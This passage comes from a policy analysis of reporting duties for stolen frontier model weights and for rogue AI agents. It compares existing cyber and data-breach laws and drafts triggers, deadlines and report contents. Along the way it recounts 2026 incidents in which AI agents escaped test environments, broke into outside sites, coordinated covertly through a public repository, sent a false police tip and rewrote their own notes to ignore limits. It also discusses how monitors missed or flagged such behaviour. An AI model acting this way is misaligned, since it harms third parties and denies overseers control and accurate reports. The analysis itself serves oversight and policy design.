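Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but nobody has to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed several target dates before sending the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

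CISA's 2024 proposal is the best available guide to the final rule. It would cover organisations in 16 sectors that are too large to count as small businesses, and certain kinds of organisation of any size, such as hospitals and some defence contractors. CISA estimated the total at about 316,000 (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so a leading AI developer would very likely qualify. That could change, because CISA asked in February whether it should alter or drop the size test (Mondaq, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). If CISA dropped the test, a developer would be covered only if it fitted one of the categories that apply at any size.

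Under the proposal, a covered organisation, whether or not it is listed on a stock market, must report a "substantial" incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. An incident can qualify by causing a substantial loss of confidentiality, so the theft of a developer's most valuable file should meet the test even though nothing has stopped working. The report would be due on day 13 if the data transfer noticed on day 10 was enough for a reasonable belief, or on day 17 if the developer could reasonably wait for confirmation.

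CIRCIA would suit a stolen model better than the securities rule does, because reports go to a security agency and stay confidential, although CISA can share them with other federal agencies. Under the proposal, organisations would have to send supplementary reports as they learned more and keep records for two years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) quotes a security executive who says that CISA will be able to issue subpoenas and that the government can go to court to enforce the law.

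The final rule could easily be narrower. Businesses told CISA that its proposed definition would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents. If CISA responds by covering only incidents that interrupt operations, a thief could quietly copy a model without triggering a report. Until the rule takes effect, a developer can report the theft through CISA's website but does not have to.

Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains that cleared defence contractors must already report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours. A developer with such a contract would have to check whether the intruder had reached systems or information that the contract protects. An unreleased commercial model may be on entirely separate servers, in which case its theft might not trigger the duty.

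### Data breach laws

Data breach laws apply to almost every large company, but only when an incident involves personal data. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach of personal data it controls, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Every US state also has a breach law, which generally requires a company to tell residents when an intruder has taken details such as their Social Security or bank account numbers. Many states also require the company to notify the state attorney general, often only when the breach affects more than a set number of people. Deadlines vary by state.

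State breach laws seem to help with identity theft, the problem they address. The SEC cites a study by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, which found that the laws had reduced it by 6.1%. But they don't require a report in the invented case, because the intruder took model weights and no personal data.

A European regulator might not accept that last fact. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If someone could extract people's details from the stolen weights, the theft might be a personal data breach, with a report due on day 13 or 17. The duty to report would then depend on what the model had memorised about individuals, not on what a criminal could do with the model.

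### The NIS2 directive

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. The list includes cloud computing providers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not AI developers as such. It is less clear whether the directive covers a company that only sells access to its own models over the internet, though such a company could well count as a cloud provider because the directive defines cloud computing broadly. EU countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many were late, so a developer also has to check the law of the country that supervises it.

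Article 23 of the directive requires reports in stages. The organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that notification. The reports go to the national computer security incident response team or another authority the country chooses.

In 2024 the European Commission adopted Regulation 2024/2690, which specifies which incidents are significant for cloud providers and several other kinds of digital company. An incident is significant if it has led, or could lead, to the theft of the company's trade secrets, even if nobody is injured and no service fails. Unreleased weights are almost certainly a trade secret, since they are valuable partly because competitors don't have them, and the developer takes care to protect them.

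The trade-secret criterion is specific enough that reporting would be the safer course, and under the directive, notifying an authority does not in itself increase a company's liability. A developer could still object that Article 23 concerns incidents with a significant impact on the services a company provides, and that the theft of an unreleased model does not interrupt any service.

If the developer in the invented case counts as a cloud provider and became aware of the incident on day 10, its early warning would be due on day 11 and its notification on day 13. If it became aware only on day 14, the deadlines would be days 15 and 17.

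### China's reporting measures

China has the shortest deadline. Its national measures, in force since 1 November 2025, apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) confirms that this includes foreign companies. The developer in the invented case would not have to report if it did no business in China, but a company training models in Shanghai would have to consider the measures, even though China's AI rules do not cover weight theft.

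The measures sort incidents into four levels of severity. The reporting duty is better read as covering only the top three, because the fourth section of the measures, as translated in CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, limits it to those levels. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) agrees, but *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, treats the duty as covering all four.

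An incident can reach the lowest reportable level by causing a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan, or roughly $700,000. Training a frontier model costs far more than that, but after a theft the developer still has the model, so its direct loss might be little more than the cost of the investigation. An incident can also qualify by posing a serious threat to national security or the economy, and officials could easily decide that the theft of a leading Chinese model does so.

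The company must report to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours of becoming aware of the incident. If the incident affects critical information infrastructure, the company must instead report within one hour to the police and the authority that protects that infrastructure. It can first send the basic facts, including the impact so far and the steps it has taken, and add an analysis of the causes within 24 hours. It must then send a full account within 30 days of resolving the incident. A company that took proper precautions and reported on time may receive a lower penalty or none. The penalty is heavier if a late or false report leads to serious harm.

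### The duties side by side

Where the table gives two dates, the first applies if the signs on day 10 were enough to start the reporting period, and the second applies if the period started with confirmation on day 14.

| Law or code | Recipient | Privately held developer | Listed developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule | The public, through a filing with the SEC | No report | Day 18, if it judges the theft material on day 14 |
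| CIRCIA | CISA | No report yet; day 13 or 17 under the proposed rule | Same |
| US defence contracting rules | Department of War | Only if the theft affects systems or information the contract protects | Same |
| Data breach laws | Data protection authorities in the EU; residents and often the attorney general in US states | No report | Same |
| NIS2 | National response team or other authority | If it is a cloud provider, early warning on day 11 or 15 and notification on day 13 or 17 | Same |
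| China's measures | Provincial cyberspace office | No report without networks or services in China; otherwise within four hours on day 10 or 14, if serious enough | Same |
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | State agencies | No report, because nobody is hurt | Same |
| EU code of practice | AI Office | Probably day 15 or 19 | Same |

On these facts, a private developer without a relevant defence contract has no duty to tell any American government body that someone has stolen its model. Its clearest duty is to report the theft to the AI Office in Brussels, and it has this duty because it signed a voluntary code. A publicly listed developer would notify its shareholders if it considered the theft important enough to them, and the American government would probably learn of the theft from that notice.

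### Why the fit is poor

Legislators wrote most of these laws to protect a company's investors, the people whose data it holds, or the people who depend on it for an essential service. A stolen model mainly endangers people outside all three groups. For example, a criminal might use the copy to break into a hospital a year later, harming patients who may never have owned the developer's shares or used its products.

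Cybersecurity law already deals with some costs that fall on outsiders (externalities). The SEC cites work by Gordon and colleagues on private companies that own critical infrastructure, where a breach at one firm can cause losses throughout the economy. CIRCIA and NIS2 require such firms to report incidents. But lawmakers mostly had in mind disruptions to services such as electricity. After a model is stolen, both the owner and the thief can use it, so a reporting test based on disruption could miss the theft.

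The reports also focus on the intrusion. CISA's new form records whether an incident involved malware, hacking, deception or an insider, and describes the attacker's methods in standard terms. These details help the agency connect attacks and warn other likely targets, which may include rival AI developers. To judge the danger from the stolen model, officials would also need to know what it can do.

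One practical advantage of general cyber law is that it uses agencies that already receive and investigate intrusion reports. CISA could list the theft of frontier model weights as a substantial incident in its rule, which might be quicker than setting up a new system. The EU's trade-secret criterion shows that a general law can cover theft before it causes harm. But the criterion also covers other stolen trade secrets, such as a pricing formula, and it doesn't apply to developers outside the listed kinds of company.

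## Specifying who must report and which events trigger an alert

General cybersecurity law doesn't reliably cover the theft of a model, so a government that wants to hear of one needs a reporting duty written for that purpose. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides a reporting duty into four elements: the body that receives the report, the event that triggers it, the deadline and the consequence of not reporting. Half of the twenty jurisdictions had no duty to report serious AI incidents, and the duties in the other half were incomplete. Before settling the four elements, a drafter has to decide who owes the duty and which models it covers, because a trigger is useless if the company that sees the event doesn't have to report it.

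### Who reports

The developer is the natural first choice to report incidents because it has the logs. A compute threshold is an easy way to decide which developers to include, since a company knows before any incident how much compute it has used. A revenue threshold spares small firms the paperwork, but it can also exempt low-revenue developers whose models are just as useful to a thief. Anthropic's proposed alternative test, which counts research spending as well as revenue, would at least include a lab that spends heavily on research but sells nothing.

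Representative Moran's bill would instead have the Department of Commerce designate the models capable enough to pose significant risks, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Designation targets dangerous models directly, but an intruder could steal a model during training, before officials had designated it. A compute threshold would cover that model from the start, and the rule could also let the agency add smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

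Outside evaluators may see an incident before the developer does. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that would require evaluators to register with the Department of Commerce and report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. That wording fits a future danger better than a break-in that has already ended. A duty on evaluators is still worthwhile because they often depend on developers for access and fees, and they could tell a client who would prefer silence that the law requires them to report. Developers might respond by hiring fewer evaluators. The draft bill addresses this by requiring regular outside reviews.

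Cloud companies may notice a large transfer of data out of a customer's servers, but they usually can't tell what the customer is running, and a general duty to find out would require them to inspect private work. It makes more sense to require a cloud company to alert the agency only if an intruder breached servers on which it knew a developer kept model weights. In other cases, the company would keep its logs and warn the customer.

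Victims should be able to report but shouldn't have to, since many won't know that an AI agent was involved. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that people in different positions often know different things about the same event. In the American database of aircraft collisions with wildlife, for example, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. The paper also cites a European poll of consumers who had reported a faulty product, in which 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If victims of AI agents behave similarly, few will tell a regulator, so a complaint to a developer should count as evidence that can trigger the developer's duty to report.

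### Models in training, testing and internal use

A reporting duty limited to models in public use would have missed nearly all known 2026 incidents. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) sorts 22 incidents by setting, and only one happened in deployment. Twelve happened in evaluations and six in internal tests. The other three began in training or evaluation environments from which agents reached public services. Companies were searching their test logs that summer, so the count probably overstates the share of incidents that happen in testing. But even after a large correction, a rule for released models would miss many incidents.

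Arnold and Llerena expect the gap to grow. Developers use their own models first, and their internal versions are often more capable than anything on sale and have fewer safeguards. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity because it wanted to measure what the models could do. If companies increasingly use such models to speed up their own research, outsiders will know less and less about the most capable systems.

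Incidents contained within a company's own systems are the hardest to learn about. CNAS reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research points out that companies face less pressure to disclose them than incidents that harm third parties. GovAI would expand mandatory reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It argues in its brief that the public heard of recent cases only through independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

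IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes also requiring developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would help officials understand a later alert, because they would already know roughly what the stolen or misbehaving model could do. It can't replace the alert, since the developer writes it before anything has gone wrong.

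### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger based on harm is the simplest to apply, because a company can't easily deny that someone has died. It also produces the fewest reports, so officials won't waste time on trivial incidents. But Arnold and Llerena argue that if a law covers only mass casualties or enormous losses, the government will learn little from the reports that it doesn't already know.

Arnold and Llerena also object to triggers that depend on what an incident proves, such as California's fourth, which covers deceptive models. This requires a developer to establish, before it reports, facts that the report should help officials obtain, so the developer can avoid reporting by not finding them. Arnold and Llerena would make deception or loss of control sufficient to trigger a report, but not necessary.

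A developer might object that reports are burdensome and carry legal risk, so the state should have some reason before demanding one. This objection is stronger against long reports than short ones. Arnold and Llerena accept it and use a broad trigger for brief notices and a narrow one for demanding disclosures.

The second kind of trigger is a list of events that a developer must report whether or not they cause harm. The list in Moran's bill includes unauthorised access to weights, attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful systems. Staff can check most events against a list in minutes. However, drafters can only list events they foresee, and a drafter writing in 2024 would probably not have foreseen agents turning a dormant wiki into a message board.

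A list also works badly if it names categories instead of actions. OpenAI said in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question, to be covered in research publications. It followed its security procedures for the Hugging Face incident because that incident had harmed other people's security, but it classed the wiki incident as misalignment and disclosed nothing specific about it. If the trigger had been "a security incident", OpenAI's choice of label could have determined whether it had to report. A trigger such as "an agent changed someone else's website without permission" would make it much harder to avoid reporting by relabeling the event.

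A third kind of trigger is new information about risk. Arnold and Llerena suggest covering information that is unexpected, that shows advanced abilities in fields such as biology or cyberattacks, or that reveals a failure of safety or security. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a more exact version in which a developer would write a structured argument, before releasing a model, that it doesn't threaten national security. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. For example, if it had claimed that its model couldn't help a novice attack a power grid, and then found a novice using the model to do so, it would have to report this.

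This approach has the advantage of covering unexpected events, but it also gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this problem and suggests that the agency review each argument and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But Ortega's proposal covers only publicly deployed models, and a theft of weights would be reportable only if the argument included a claim about security. An easier way to cover unexpected events is to start with a list of reportable events and let the agency add to it by regulation. The agency could also remove events that officials have come to understand well, as Arnold and Llerena propose.

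### Near misses, floods of reports and skipped tests

Triggers based on near misses have the best record in other industries. In 2024 an American nuclear plant had to notify its regulator because a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, even though Ortega notes there was no sign of a meltdown. International aviation rules require investigations of near misses without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Harmful incidents are rare compared with near misses, so an industry that studies only the harmful ones learns slowly. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

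GovAI recommends making near misses reportable because it thinks a future incident could reveal an important safety failure and still fall below every threshold.

The same figures support the Frontier Model Forum's warning that a broad trigger would hide serious reports among minor ones. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Four companies disclosed about 15 cases between July and October in which agents reached an outside party. At 300 to one, those cases would come with about 4,500 near misses. The ratio comes from healthcare and is an upper estimate, but it indicates how much a small office might have to read. The Forum adds that companies would interpret a vague definition differently, so officials couldn't compare their reports.

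The number of reports is much more manageable if the law lists the events that companies must report. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and one office could read that many short notices.

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports a suggestion, close to the Forum's preference, to make reporting mandatory for deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near misses. Voluntary systems can work well, and NASA's system for American aviation has received more than two million reports. But Wei and Heim report that when the railway regulator copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers look more like the railways, because they compete hard and guard technical details closely.

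A better compromise would be to require companies to record near misses and submit summaries of them at regular intervals. Banking rules treat near misses in roughly this way, as data for managing risk. Officials could then keep the alert line free for events that need a quick response.

The other danger is that companies will test less if tests create things to report. Arnold and Llerena think this is likely where the duty to report arises only from a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, because a company can then avoid reporting by assessing less. They would set minimum requirements and let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Basing the trigger on what an agent did to a real system also helps. A company would then not have to send an alert if it found in a sealed test that its model could hack a bank, but it would have to report a model that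 had hacked one, however little testing it had planned.

### How certain the developer must be

The law must also specify how sure a developer must be before it has to report. If the law requires confirmation, false alarms will be rare, but the developer controls the investigation and can prolong it. That standard would have allowed OpenAI's 29 days of checking in the Medicare case. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports that agents may also have affected three other Australian government health sites, but that nobody had confirmed this. A developer could leave such cases unreported indefinitely under a confirmation standard.

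A reasonable-belief standard starts the duty to report earlier, but a company can get around it by keeping information from the executives responsible for reporting. If an engineer is certain that an agent has escaped but those executives have heard nothing, the company can argue that it held no belief. This could have mattered in the wiki case, where some employees may have known in June and senior staff only in August. The law should therefore count what any employee or contractor working on security or testing knows as the developer's own knowledge.

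Suspicion is the lowest standard for triggering a report, and companies can abuse it. A company with cautious lawyers might report everything, which would make the important alerts hard to find. A less scrupulous company might turn off some of its monitoring so that it has fewer grounds for suspicion.

"Reasonable grounds to suspect" seems the best standard. It depends on the evidence the developer holds and doesn't require anyone there to have reached a conclusion. The developer can withdraw the alert if the suspicion proves wrong.

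Lawmakers should draft exceptions as carefully as standards of proof. Wei and Heim describe state data breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key, and states that closed the loophole then received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. A reporting law for model weights should exempt encrypted copies only if the developer can show that the key is safe.

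### Attacks by unidentified agents and open models

A victim often can't tell whose agent attacked it. The evidence linking the attack on the German wiki to OpenAI was circumstantial. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, about half the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees later visited the site. Anyone can choose the name "OpenAIResearcher", and Microsoft has many cloud customers. The employees' visits were better evidence, but few victims would know how to look for them.

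A victim's report should therefore not have to name a developer. The agency could send the times and internet addresses from the victim's logs to every covered developer, and each would search its own records. A match would give the developer reasonable grounds to suspect, which would trigger its duty to report. This would have helped in the RubyGems case, where four months passed before anyone publicly identified the likely attacker.

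GovAI also wants developers to make their agents easier to trace. Developers could, for example, run tests only from internet addresses registered with the agency. This would identify an agent that left a test without trying to hide, but it might not identify one that used an anonymity network, which the agents on the wiki had discussed.

Attribution is even harder when the agent runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that laws based on training compute can't account for agents, whose danger depends on their autonomy and tools. They cite a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. Because the developer of an open model can't see what users do with it, Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the companies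 that supply and run agents.

The objection is sound, but the remedy would cover a very large group, because people have deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools. A drafter could reasonably start with frontier developers, who have the most capable unreleased models and the logs to report from, and later add companies that run large numbers of agents. Until then, the rule would have a gap. Tech Policy Press notes that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped its test environment, though it didn't enter anyone else's systems.

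### A candidate trigger

The following wording puts these choices together:

> A developer of a frontier model, or anyone testing the model with the developer's agreement, must alert the agency when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that (1) a person or a model has copied or gained access to the model's weights without the developer's permission; (2) an AI agent that the developer or tester was running has got past a security control, on any system, in a way the developer did not authorise; or (3) such an agent has changed, submitted or published something on another party's system in a way the developer did not authorise. This duty applies even if no one has been harmed and even if the developer has not released the model.

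The wording leaves out "uninstructed", the federal agencies' test for a control incident. A developer may need weeks to learn whether an attacker hijacked its agent, but it knows almost immediately that it didn't authorise a break-in.

The table compares the candidate trigger with two alternatives. The harm-only rule requires an alert once an event has caused death, injury or serious damage to property. The near-miss rule covers every event in the candidate, plus any event that could foreseeably have led to one of those events or to harm. All three apply to the same developers, testers and models and use the same standard of certainty, so they differ only in which events trigger an alert.

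| Case | Candidate | Harm only | All near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over an internal server | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| OpenAI agents, German wiki | Yes | No | Yes |
| RubyGems, attributed to OpenAI agents | Yes, on suspicion | No | Yes, on suspicion |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agents enter US Commerce Department, SEC and university sites | Yes | No | Yes |
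| Google's Gemini, three companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude, three organisations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta model, a third party's service | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic model, visa applications | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic model, Philadelphia police tip | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 tries to add malicious code to a public project in a UK government test | Yes | No | Yes |
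| Kimi K3 leaves its test environment | Only if the testers had Moonshot's agreement | No | Same |
| OpenAI model uses other people's exposed access keys | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI agents swap files through a public website | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI models use a software repository as a message board | If someone else owned it | No | Yes |
| OpenAI models edit their own summaries to hide mistakes | No | No | Arguable |
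| TanStack attack on OpenAI | No | No | Yes |
| Red team reaches Anthropic's Slack | No | No | Arguable |
| **Stolen weights that nobody has used** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |

The information about the American government and university sites comes from FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*, which gives few details about what the agents did there.

The harm-only rule covers at most one of the 19 real cases, and only if the intrusion into Hugging Face did serious damage. It also requires no alert about the stolen model until someone gets hurt. The candidate rule covers at least 14 cases. It would have required an alert about OpenAI's agents by 5 July, six days before the Hugging Face intrusion began, and perhaps as early as late May, after the first warning signs.

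The candidate rule's worst failure is probably that it would miss cases in which a model edits its own notes. ITPro reports that OpenAI found 27 instances in which an unreleased model had rewritten the notes it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal limits. Officials would surely want to know about this behavior, even though no weights moved and no outside system changed. The regular summary of near misses could include such cases, but it would arrive later than an alert.

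The candidate rule also does not cover intruders who get into a developer's systems without reaching the weights, as in the TanStack attack and the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum. A drafter could add the theft of credentials or designs that would help someone reach or rebuild a model. That would make the first day's judgement harder, because staff would have to work out how the stolen files could be used. The rule also excludes misuse by customers, because its second and third parts cover only agents run by a developer or tester.

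At the other extreme, the third part covers some trivial events. Agents that put a harmless file on a public hosting site would trigger the same alert as agents that sent a false tip to the police. The agency could exempt harmless events by regulation after receiving a few reports of them.

The near-miss rule covers at least 16 of the 19 cases, including the TanStack attack. But it would require an alert for every test environment briefly left open to the internet, and possibly for every successful security drill. It also depends on staff judging what could foreseeably have happened. Ortega criticises a similar test, the OECD's "could plausibly lead to", because an on-call team without the right experts may be unable to apply it.

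## Specifying the deadline, the recipient and the content of an alert

A rule that covers the right events can still produce late warnings. A 72-hour deadline can run from the event itself, from its detection, from a reasonable belief that it happened, or from a formal determination that it qualifies. In the 2026 incidents, these starting points are weeks or months apart.

### Where the clock starts

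A developer can't postpone a deadline that runs from the event, but it may be unable to meet it. OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal on 19 June, so a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 22 June, seven weeks before the company's security team recorded the breach. Such a rule would treat a developer whose excellent monitoring missed one event the same as a developer that did no monitoring.

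Counting the deadline from detection is fairer, but a company can delay detection by monitoring less or leaving alerts unread. If the deadline runs from reasonable belief or determination, the company can postpone these as easily as when they trigger the duty to report, and determination is the easiest to postpone.

Hoefer counts at least three clocks for the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic detected the tip 72 days later, about 28 September. If the event had been reportable under a rule like California's, which allows 15 days from discovery, a report on 13 October, 87 days after the tip, would have been on time.

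TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August as the date the Medicare breach was discovered, while Information Age reports that OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, Australian time. These may well be the same day in two time zones. If so, a 72-hour reporting period running from discovery would have expired on 15 August in Australia, 26 days before OpenAI's email. OpenAI said it had spent the intervening time validating the facts. If validation ended only when it wrote the email, a 72-hour period running from determination would have started on 10 September, and the email that Prime Minister Albanese complained about would have been sent three days before the deadline.

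The table shows when a 72-hour deadline would have expired in each case.

| Clock starts at | What a developer can delay | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Nothing | 21 July | 22 June | 14 July |
| Detection | Monitoring, and reading alerts | About 1 October | 15 August | 22 July |
| Reasonable belief | Passing evidence to the people who decide | — | 15 August or later | 23 July |
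| Determination | Finishing the investigation | — | As late as 13 September | 23 July or later |

The Hugging Face dates count from the start of the intrusion on 11 July, the internal alert on 19 July and the link OpenAI made on 20 July. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed the attack only after somebody alerted the FBI. A government body therefore knew of the attack before any deadline based on OpenAI's knowledge had started to run.

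### An alarm 30 hours before the breach

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes replaying the agents' recorded activity through the company's new monitoring system to test how much earlier OpenAI could have known. Business Today reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

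If a legal clock had started at that alarm, a 24-hour deadline would have required notice at least six hours before the breach, while a 72-hour deadline could have allowed it up to 42 hours afterward. The 24-hour notice might not have named Hugging Face, because the agents found working credentials for its users' accounts only on 10 July, the day before the intrusion. But even six hours ahead, it could have let an agency warn the platforms where agents were likely to look for test answers.

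The time between the escape and the breach may have been longer. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents regained internet access on 8 July and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. On those dates, a notice due 72 hours after the escape would have been due at about the time of the breach. The two accounts may define the escape or the breach differently.

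The replay probably makes the new system look better than it is. OpenAI ran the replay itself, had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, and has published no independent validation, as Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* points out. A real case from September is better evidence. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

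OpenAI concluded that the earlier warning would have let its staff interrupt the agents before they reached outside services, which would be better than any notice to a government. But on 27 June its on-call staff had investigated a real alert and advised that the test did not need to stop. An outside agency is most useful when a developer misjudges its own alerts.

OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on the evaluations where the incident began, so no reporting deadline would have produced this early warning. A deadline that runs from discovery, by itself, favours a company that looks less for incidents, because it will discover fewer to report.

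A drafter should therefore add a duty to detect incidents. Developers would have to monitor every training run and test in which a frontier model can use tools, have a person promptly review the most serious alerts, and search old logs when a new kind of incident is discovered. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. One company's target is weak grounds for a legal limit, but the law could require every report to state how long detection took. The agency would then learn how quickly good monitoring detects incidents and could set a limit later.

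The reporting clock can start when the duty to report does, which is when the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident. It would also start if nobody reviews a top-priority alert within, say, four hours. It shouldn't start at the first machine alert. OpenAI deliberately tunes its first layer of monitoring to catch as much as possible, even though this produces false alarms, and a report on each one would be useless.

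### First notice, updates and final report

A 24-hour deadline is practical only if the first notice is short. Where rapid reporting would interfere with containing the damage, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice, followed by a thorough report when the event is over or when officials ask for it. They would keep urgent deadlines for a small number of the most severe incidents and allow more time for many others, including those like the Hugging Face incident.

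Later evidence counts against their last point. They were writing in July, before OpenAI published its chronology, which shows that the agents turned back to OpenAI's own networks from 13 July and gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. The incident was still going on after Hugging Face had dealt with its part. Nobody can reliably tell on the first day which incidents are over, so it is safer to ask for a brief notice of every incident.

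The developer would send the first notice within 24 hours, and telephone at once if an attack is still under way. It would send an update within 72 hours of the notice, then every two weeks until it has contained the incident. It should also send an update within a day if a new victim is identified or there is a sign that someone has used stolen weights.

The final report should be due a fixed time after the first notice, because a deadline that runs from the end of the incident can drift. Sixty days seems realistic. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident 37 days after it recognised that its agents were involved, though the case spanned several companies and a great many logs. The agency could grant extensions.

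Updates also correct early mistakes. When Australia announced the Medicare breach in September, officials said that agents might have affected three other health and statistics websites. Information Age reported at the time that the deputy prime minister then said those interactions appeared "entirely normal". Its later reconstruction says that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it targeted Medicare. A reporting system that accepted only one report could have left either of the first two accounts uncorrected.

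OpenAI's slow track for publishing complex cases starts with a notice to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* quotes the company as intending to publish "an initial notice as soon as possible", but OpenAI doesn't set a deadline in hours.

### What each report should contain

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the most general list of what to report: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. CSET recommends publishing a standard format based on the list. An earlier CSET paper explains why with an example from healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

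Dixon and Frase designed their list for AI incidents of every kind, so it needs additions for security incidents. The entry on harm, for example, would be nearly blank for a stolen model that nobody has used. Officials would want to know what the model can do, whether the copy was encrypted and where the data went.

Arnold and Llerena collect more searching questions, some from the researcher Stephen Casper. Several concern how alarming the event was: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the model had, how its safeguards differed from those of public models, and how hard it was to stop. Others concern the company's conduct, such as how it detected the breach, whether it had seen similar events before, and how quickly it told the people affected. Arnold and Llerena also ask whether any harm is continuing and when the company plans to restart testing.

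Few of these questions have reliable answers on the first day. The table spreads them over the three stages.

| Subject | First notice | Updates | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Type, start time if known, whether it is continuing | Corrected chronology | Full chronology and cause |
| Model | Which model, whether released, its most dangerous known abilities | Safeguards switched off for the test | Instructions, incentives and test conditions |
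| Weights | Whether anyone may have copied them, and whether they were encrypted | Amount taken and destination | How the thief or agent reached them |
| People affected | Known or suspected victims and their countries | New victims, and when the developer told each one | Harm to each victim |
| Detection | When and how the developer found out | Similar earlier events | Why earlier signs did not lead to action |
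| Response | Steps taken, and whether the test or training has stopped | Whether containment worked | Repairs, and conditions for restarting |
| Next steps | Contact available at any hour; plans to go public | Changes to those plans | Remaining uncertainties |

The question about earlier events might have mattered a great deal in July, because staff who had to answer it for an update would have had a reason to ask other teams. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the server takeover on 5 July did not grasp the significance of agents' messages to one another, which another team had noticed in late May.

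The first notice should include any plans to announce the incident publicly, because victims and governments need time to prepare. The Australian papers show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready.

A first notice about the server takeover might have read like this:

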